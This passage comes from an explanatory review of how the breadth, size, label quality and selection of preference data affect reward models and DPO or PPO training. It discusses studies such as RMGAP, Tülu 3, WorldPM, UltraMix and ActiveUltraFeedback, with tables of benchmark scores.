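| Training data | Subject matter | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture for the OLMo 2 1B model | General | 69.4 |
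| All datasets combined | General | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | General | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | General, several languages | 68.2 |
| AceCodePair-300K | Code | 65.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | General | 63.6 |
| WildGuardMix | Safety | 63.0 |
| Math-Step-DPO-10K | Maths | 60.2 |
| OpenHermesPreferences | General | 56.5 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness data | Safety | 44.8 |

Datasets limited to maths, code or safety all scored 65.0 or lower, while the best general ones reached 68 or 69. The harmlessness data did worst. The reward model trained on it often ordered pairs less accurately than chance, which suggests that it had learned preferences that were wrong for other kinds of request. This fits the argument for breadth, since narrow datasets prepare a reward model poorly for varied tests.

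However, the models trained on two general datasets, OpenHermesPreferences and HelpSteer2, scored below the one trained on 300,000 pairs about code. Combining all the datasets gave the most data and the widest range of subjects, but the resulting model scored half a point below the one trained on the best single mixture. The datasets differ in size, response quality and the people or models that judged the responses, so the table can't show how much each factor contributed.

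*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a deliberate attempt at breadth, with human judgements across diverse tasks and languages. A reward model trained on it scored 4.6 points higher than one trained on HelpSteer2, an earlier set of about 10,000 human-judged pairs. Some of that gain may come from the wider range of tasks, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. A model trained on UltraFeedback, which uses judgements from GPT-4, scored slightly higher than the one trained on HelpSteer3, so neither breadth nor human judges guaranteed a higher score.

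Two collections of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, come closer to a test of size alone. According to their names, they contain 55,000 and 100,000 preferences. The larger collection gave a slightly lower average, 61.7 against 62.5. But on the one benchmark built from Chatbot Arena votes, it scored 69.4, the highest of any dataset in the comparison, against 67.1 for the smaller collection. Similarly, Cui and colleagues' extra preference datasets had raised accuracy only on comparisons from their own sources.

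### Adding millions of pairs

Liu and colleagues then tested the effect of adding much more data. They started with a small set of checked pairs and added more from the public pool in eight rounds, reaching about a million pairs and training a reward model after each round. In one version, they used the labels as published. In another, language models checked the labels without human help. In a third, people checked some pairs, and language models used those judgements as examples when checking others. A fourth version added pairs that had failed these checks, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped.

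| Rounds completed | Labels as published | Checked by models alone | Checked with human guidance | With human guidance, plus swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

All four versions drew on the same pool, and so on the same range of prompts. With the published labels, eight rounds of extra data raised the average by only 2.2 points, and training on a further 12 million unchecked pairs gave a model no better than the starting one. With human guidance, the average rose by eight to ten points over the eight rounds and kept rising with millions more pairs. More preference data can evidently keep improving reward models even at very large sizes, but only if the labels are good enough.

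The quality of human checking mattered too. In a separate experiment with one round of data, the starting model scored 71.0. Human checks raised the score to 71.4 when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, and to 74.2 when they also had written guidelines for each pair and tools such as a search engine.

Liu and colleagues chose new pairs in a way that makes it harder to separate size from coverage. After each round, they tested the reward model on pairs that people had labelled. For every pair it got wrong, they added the eight most similar pairs from the pool, based on the conversation and a description of the task. For a pair it got right with 90% confidence, they added only one. Each round therefore shifted the data towards the kinds of request that the model judged badly, much as error analysis does for instruction data.

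A small share of a varied dataset was enough to train a strong reward model. Liu and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, after training on 290,000 pairs, about 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset. This was an early point in a single training run, so the 290,000 pairs were probably close to a random sample of the mixture and nearly as varied. The rest of the data helped, though with diminishing returns. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

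The 26 million pairs may contain far fewer unique prompts. Liu and colleagues removed duplicates only when the conversation and both responses matched, so a prompt could appear many times with different responses. The scaling experiments increased the numbers of prompts and pairs together, so they do not show which produced the gains.

*WorldPM* (2025) reports on scale with a different source of data, 15 million preference pairs from public forums with varied communities of users. Its reward models had 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The effect of scale depended on the kind of test:

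- Detecting deceptive features in a response improved steadily with more data and larger models.
- Judging knowledge that has well-defined answers improved markedly only in the larger models.
- Matching the subjective preferences of a small number of people or AI models did not improve with scale.

The last result may mean that millions of strangers' votes contain little information about a particular group's tastes. It is also another reason to be careful with averages across benchmarks, since extra data can raise some component scores and leave others unchanged.

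Reward models trained first on the forum data also generalised better after further training on smaller datasets of 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 human preference pairs, with gains of more than 5% on many important subtasks. This resembles what the theory of learning shared features from many tasks predicts. But *WorldPM* does not compare forum data from many communities with an equal amount from a few, so the benefit could come from the dataset's size as much as its breadth.

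### Prompts that change which response is best

Most preference datasets pair each prompt with its own responses, so a reward model can do fairly well by learning what good responses look like in general. But the better response often depends on what the user asked for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether reward models take this into account.

The researchers started with 1,097 prompts about chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each one, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, then four new prompts that each made a different response the best fit. For example, one prompt about the meaning of "armed robbery" asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a short, formal response, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a longer,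 casual one.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time. Each response is the right one for exactly one of the four prompts, so this model would choose the best response 25% of the time and order 50% of the pairs correctly. The best of the 24 systems Zhou and Li tested did better than that, but not by a wide margin:

| System | Pairs ordered correctly | Best of four chosen |
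|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank the responses | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| URM, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Skywork-Reward, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| Tülu 3 reward model, 8 billion parameters | 62.7% | 39.3% |

Of the two Skywork models based on Llama-3.1-8B, the newer one was trained on about 300 times as many pairs. It averaged almost 16 points higher on the seven standard benchmarks but ordered only 3.3 points more of the RMGAP pairs correctly. URM, whose developers built on the 2024 Skywork data, came within a point of the newer model. Millions of extra comparisons evidently improved these models' judgment of general response quality much more than their judgment of what a particular prompt calls for.

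Reward models might benefit more from seeing the same two responses under several prompts, with the preferred response changing from prompt to prompt, than from a larger number of prompts. A reward model could not do well on such data by judging the responses alone. Developers could reuse responses they already have and would need only new prompts and judgements. Zhou and Li did not train any models on such data, so the idea remains untested.

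Each prompt in the benchmark also has two reworded versions. The Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for the prompted Qwen3-235B. The larger model chose the best response about as often, but its rankings were much more sensitive to phrasing. Rewording prompts adds little coverage to instruction data, but training a reward model on reworded prompts with the same judgement might make its rankings more stable.

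RMGAP uses only English prompts that ask for different styles, so a low score does not mean that a reward model fails on unfamiliar subjects. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and real users may express their preferences less clearly or in ways that the five style dimensions miss. Zhou and Li did not check whether training on the judgements of higher-scoring reward models produces better assistants.

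## Training on preferences: new prompts or repeated prompts

Developers can also use preference pairs to train the assistant itself, most often with DPO. Published results conflict on whether to collect new prompts or more judgements on old ones. Two teams building large models found no benefit from repeating prompts, but a comparison at equal annotation cost found that fewer prompts with more responses to each did better.

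### Repeated prompts in Tülu 3 and Ling

Lambert and colleagues enlarged UltraFeedback by pairing its four responses per prompt in more ways. After DPO, the model trained on 383,000 pairs did about as well on average as the one trained on 64,000. Scores on AlpacaEval, the maths test GSM8K and the reading test DROP fell slightly as the number of pairs per prompt increased.

Adding preference pairs that each had their own prompt produced noticeable gains on several tests. Lambert and colleagues also got slightly better results from prompts the model had not seen than from 100,000 prompts from the same public datasets that it had already seen in instruction tuning. The two sets probably covered similar tasks, so the unseen prompts may have done better because the model had already learned a good response to each reused prompt. Their best mixture combined seen and unseen prompts.

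However, new prompts did not always help. Adding preference data for synthetic maths and code prompts improved neither maths nor code scores and slightly lowered the average. The final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model leaves out 82,783 pairs with unseen WildChat prompts, although the 70-billion-parameter model's dataset includes them. Average scores for the mixtures tested on the smaller model ranged only from 60.5 to 62.3. Two mixtures that appear to contain the same sources scored 61.25 and 62.27, so noise could explain much of that range.

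*Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, Ant Group, 2025) reports a similar experiment on the team's own models. The team sampled extra responses to existing prompts at different temperatures to give DPO more training data. The models performed slightly worse than those trained on the original dataset, and the team concluded that unique and varied prompts matter more than volume.

### An equal budget of judged responses

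Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, fixed the number of responses to be judged and varied how they were spread over prompts. They started from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness with two responses per prompt. Two language models, Curie and Alpaca, generated a third and fourth response. A small reward model then ranked all the responses, replacing the original human judgements.

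They trained two pretrained models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used only the top-ranked response to each prompt. Preference ranking optimization (PRO) used the whole ranking of *n* responses, with this loss:

loss = − sum over k from 1 to n − 1 of log( exp(s_k) / [ exp(s_k) + … + exp(s_n) ] )

Here s_k is the log probability the model assigns to the response ranked *k*, multiplied by a factor that depends on the gaps between reward scores. With two responses, there is one contrast. With four, PRO contrasts the best response with the other three, the second with the two below it, and the third with the last. PRO also includes the ordinary supervised loss on the top response.

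A second, larger reward model scored the trained models' answers to HH-RLHF test prompts. The first three columns of scores are for designs with 48,000 responses each, and the last three are for designs with 6,000 each.

| Model and method | 24,000 prompts × 2 | 16,000 × 3 | 12,000 × 4 | 3,000 × 2 | 2,000 × 3 | 1,500 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 52.3 |
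| OPT-1.3B, supervised | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 51.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, supervised | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

In all eight comparisons, models trained on four responses per prompt scored 1.3 to 2.4 points higher than models trained on two responses per prompt with twice as many prompts. The OPT results are averages over three random seeds, while each LLaMA result comes from one run. Song and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the LLaMA models' answers directly, and report that its preferences agreed with the reward model's.

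New prompts did help when the number of responses per prompt stayed the same, but less than adding responses to the same prompts. For OPT-1.3B trained with PRO, going from 12,000 to 24,000 prompts with four responses each raised the score from 55.3 to 56.0. Going from two to four responses on 12,000 prompts raised it from 52.8 to 55.3.

### Why the results differ

| | Lambert and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
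|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | 64,000 prompts, with one to six pairs each | 1,500 to 24,000 prompts, with two to four responses each |
| Source of the extra data | New pairings of four existing responses | New responses from two other models |
| Model before training | Instruction-tuned | Pretrained only |
| Training method | DPO | PRO, or supervised training on the top response |
| Test | Benchmarks of maths, code, knowledge, instruction following and chat | Reward-model scores on prompts from the same dataset |

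The most important difference is probably that the extra data improved the preferred response, which is the best of four responses instead of the better of two. If reward scores followed a bell curve, the best of two responses would average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean and the best of four would average 1.03.

Supervised training does not use the lower-ranked responses, so its results isolate the effect of having better responses to imitate. Moving from two responses per prompt to four raised supervised scores by an average of 1.7 points and PRO scores by 2.0. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the better responses, with little from the extra comparisons.

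Re-pairing UltraFeedback could not produce this gain. The usual procedure, which Lambert and colleagues follow for their own data, already chooses the best-rated of four responses and draws the rejected one at random from those with lower ratings. Using all six possible pairs adds no better response, and in three of them the preferred response is not the best of the four, so DPO trains the model to favor some mediocre responses over worse ones.

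The two findings are therefore compatible. Judging four responses to a prompt may be better than judging two, even if using every possible pair of the four wastes computing time. The number of pairs doesn't show this distinction, because the 64,000-pair and 383,000-pair datasets cost the same to annotate.

It is harder to settle whether to add new prompts or more responses per prompt. The budget in Song and colleagues' experiment does not count prompts, and in that case the rule for the best number of responses per prompt favors new prompts. But the rule assumes responses are a random sample, so collecting more only reduces noise. When a developer keeps the best response, collecting more also changes what the model is taught. Hou and colleagues found that more questions worked better than more solutions for a maths reward model, but they used a label for every solution and did not pick out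 the best one.

The tests also favored different things. Both reward models in Song and colleagues' study came from the OpenAssistant project and probably share many preferences. If so, choosing the responses that one scores highest would raise scores from the other. The new prompts and the test prompts also came from HH-RLHF, so the experiment could provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of request, where extra prompts would be most likely to help.

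The starting models also differed. OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B had not been instruction-tuned, so preference training had to teach them to answer requests as well. A good response to imitate helps such models more than it helps a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

The decline the Ling Team saw may be due to the source of its responses. Samples from one model at several temperatures are likely to be similar in content and quality, so comparing two of them gives weak evidence about what makes a response better. Curie and Alpaca, by contrast, added responses from outside the original dataset's models.

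### A formula for prompt diversity

Song and colleagues suspected that the number of prompts is a poor measure of their diversity, so they proposed another:

d = (distinct word pairs / all word pairs) × m^p

Here *m* is the number of prompts, and a word pair is two consecutive tokens. The exponent *p*, which they set to 0.5, makes each additional prompt count for less. They drew subsets of 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, with two, three or four responses to each, and trained OPT-1.3B on all 24 combinations. The models' reward scores rose almost linearly with *d*. The mean squared error of the fit was 0.000028 for PRO and 0.0000088 for supervised training. With PRO, a straight line fitted to the number of prompts instead had an error of 0.00012. If the errors are on a scale where a score of 55 is 0.55, the typical errors are about 0.5, 0.3 and 1.1 points, respectively.

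The better fit is weak evidence that diversity drives performance. Scores rise quickly at first and then level off, so the square root of the number of prompts would fit them better than a straight line even if every prompt were equally varied. The paper's procedure for choosing *p* is also to try values until the line fits best, so part of the good fit would come from the choice of *p*.

Word pairs are also a crude guide to content. "Write a poem about autumn" and "Write a poem about winter" contain eight word pairs, five of them distinct, so *d* is 0.625 × √2 = 0.88. If the second prompt were "Compose some autumn verse", all seven pairs would be distinct and *d* would be 1.41. The formula scores the reworded request higher than the new topic, a flaw it shares with the ROUGE-L filter.

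A fairer test holds the number of prompts fixed. Song and colleagues added 6,000 prompts to an initial 6,000, either at random or by choosing those that shared the fewest word pairs with existing ones. The selection raised *d* from 18.86 to 19.75. Reward scores rose in five of six comparisons, and the average gain across all six was 0.25 points. The paper describes the improvement as slight and attributes the exception to normal fluctuation, which could also explain some of the gains.

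### Which prompts help

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) split UltraFeedback by the public dataset each prompt came from and trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with DPO on each part separately. The averages below cover factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

| Source of prompts | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average |
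|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| FLAN | 20,939 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 48.9 | 58.9 |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 47.5 | 59.9 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 47.5 | 58.4 | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 43.9 | 60.2 | 50.3 | 57.9 |
| FalseQA (questions with false premises) | 2,339 | 44.0 | 60.8 | 45.5 | 57.8 |
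| TruthfulQA | 811 | 44.5 | 55.7 | 45.4 | 56.7 |

Different prompts improved different skills. Real conversations from ShareGPT improved instruction following more than any other single source but lowered the coding score. FLAN's language-processing tasks improved truthfulness the most. Ivison and colleagues conclude that varied prompts are important because each source was best in at least one category. That is true of five of the six sources, though some of the leads are tiny. The exception is TruthfulQA, which did not lead in any category, including truthfulness, but had only 811 prompts.

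The full dataset beat its best part by 2.1 points, but it was also about three times as large. Three other subsets allow a comparison at closer to equal size. Each contained 10,000 prompts, apparently from all the sources, with responses from only one group of models: strong, middling or weak. They averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, no better than the 58.1 and 58.6 from about 10,000 prompts of a single source. This is evidence against a benefit from mixing sources, although restricting the responses to models of similar strength may have made the preferred and rejected responses harder to tell apart.

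Ivison and colleagues ran the same training on 14 preference datasets and found that dataset size predicted little about the resulting scores. SHP-2, with half a million pairs from votes on web forums, gave an average score of 56.9, almost the same as no preference training. HelpSteer gave 58.0 with 9,270 pairs, and HH-RLHF gave 58.1 with 158,530. UltraFeedback scored highest, at 61.0, but dropped to 60.3 when they chose its pairs by GPT-4's single overall score instead of the average of its scores for separate aspects. Both versions used the same prompts, so the 0.7-point drop came from the way the judgements were made. That drop is about a third of the difference between the whole dataset and its best part.

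### A smaller mixture of five datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public preference datasets. Training Llama-3.1-8B on one that contains only code raised its HumanEval score from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. Its average over 14 benchmarks barely changed. The same data did not cause a similar drop in Qwen-2.5-7B, which had been through the same instruction tuning.

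The Tülu 3 preference data, the largest of the five datasets, did best overall. Djuhera and colleagues then tried to beat it with a smaller selection from all five, called UltraMix, which they built in three steps:

1. A language model rated each prompt, and a reward model scored both responses. They removed duplicates and kept pairs with good or excellent prompts and a preferred response that the reward model also preferred, dropping those with the lowest rewards. This left 170,000 pairs.
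2. They added 17,000 pairs on maths and code that met the reward condition.
3. They added 3,000 requests for information and reasoning problems with high rewards but only average prompts, to make up for the instruction-following data that the first filter had removed.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | About 270,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
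| UltraMix, step 1 | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, step 2 | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, step 3 | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

All eight models tested scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher with the final mixture than with the Tülu 3 data, which had more pairs (the mixture had 30% fewer). Adding the last 3,000 pairs raised every model's average, but by only 0.2 to 0.7 points.

These results suggest that restoring missing kinds of request is more efficient than keeping all the data, but quality explains part of the gain. The reward model's scores conflicted with the published preference in 20% to 30% of pairs in the four general datasets, and UltraMix excluded these pairs. Djuhera and colleagues found that no single filter was enough and attributed the gain to the combination of prompt quality, reward and task.

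The published task shares do not help separate these causes because they do not match the recipe. Requests for information supposedly rose from 33.4% of the 187,000 pairs to 38.7% of the 190,000, an increase of about 11,000 pairs, but the recipe added only 3,000. The paper also gives the share of maths in the Tülu 3 data as 17% in one part and 5.3% in another. It is therefore unclear whether UltraMix has a broader balance of tasks than the data it beat.

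### Choosing a better pair for each prompt

A developer can also keep the prompts and the number of judgements fixed and choose more carefully which responses to compare. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from 30 open models. A group of small networks predicted each response's reward, and their disagreement served as an estimate of uncertainty. A selection method then chose two responses for a language model to judge. The networks trained on the new judgements before the next batch of prompts.

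They introduced two selection methods that look for pairs of responses with a large difference in quality. DRTS draws a plausible reward for each response from the predictor's estimates, then matches the response that has the highest draw in one round with the one that has the lowest in another. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could most plausibly beat the other by a wide margin.

The table gives the gain in percentage points over the Tülu 3 8B instruction-tuned model. The chat and skills column averages GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval after DPO. The last column is the RewardBench 2 accuracy of a reward model trained on the same pairs.

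| How the pair is chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Chat and skills | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four against a random other | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Two responses likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large model against small model, both Qwen 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
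| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The prompts were the same in every row, yet the gains from DPO differed by a factor of six. Pairs of two strong responses produced the smallest gain. This fits the explanation for the weak results from re-pairing, since three of the six pairs made from four ranked responses are neighbors in the ranking.

Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than models trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the UltraFeedback procedure. Every pair had its own prompt, so the better models were trained on far fewer prompts as well as fewer judgements. Much of the average gain came from AlpacaEval, where DRTS gained 25.9 points. Its gains on GSM8K and IFEval were 5.5 and 5.0, about twice those from random pairs.

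Reward models, by contrast, needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection, and random pairs worked well. Always comparing responses from the same two Qwen models produced the best assistant after DPO but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of diversity in the responses. A reward model has to score many kinds of response, so it probably needs to see more of them than a model that only has to improve its own responses.

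Melikidze and colleagues repeated the work on three larger pools of 80,000, 140,000 and 272,000 prompts, the last from Tülu 3. DRTS and DeltaUCB produced better assistants than the original preference data in every pool. Their system uses every prompt it is given, and they leave choosing prompts to future work. It also reduces only the amount of judging, since 30 models have to respond to each prompt before the selection starts.

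### More prompts for reinforcement learning

Prompts for reinforcement learning are easy to add because nobody has to write or judge responses to them. Ivison and colleagues, again using Tülu 2, tested whether changing the prompts helps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

They first searched public datasets for 20,000 maths and 20,000 code prompts and mixed them with UltraFeedback's prompts. From this pool they drew 60,908 prompts at random, the same number as in UltraFeedback. About 40% of these concerned maths or code. They used four reward models, each with 13 or 70 billion parameters and trained on either UltraFeedback or a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets.

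| Reward model | Average, UltraFeedback prompts | Average, remixed prompts | GSM8K, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K, remixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| 13B, six datasets | 61.6 | 60.9 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| 70B, six datasets | 61.8 | 61.1 | 51.5 | 52.0 |

The remixed prompts lowered the average slightly with all four reward models and did not reliably raise the maths score. Training on all the new and UltraFeedback prompts, instead of a sample, did not help either. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already varied enough, so shifting the mixture towards maths and code took training away from other tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the remixed prompts cut the average from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. A fall that large looks more like a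 training run that went wrong than an ordinary effect of the prompt mixture.

Training the reward model on a wider range of data did not improve the assistant either. Moving from UltraFeedback to the six datasets raised the 13-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the assistant trained with it scored 0.6 points lower on average.

Prompts that closely matched the test helped when the reward model was strong. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Tülu 2's GSM8K score rose from 46% to as much as 62%. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. Reinforcement learning can use a new prompt only if the reward model can tell good responses to it from bad ones, so a developer who adds unfamiliar prompts may first need preference data that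 covers them.
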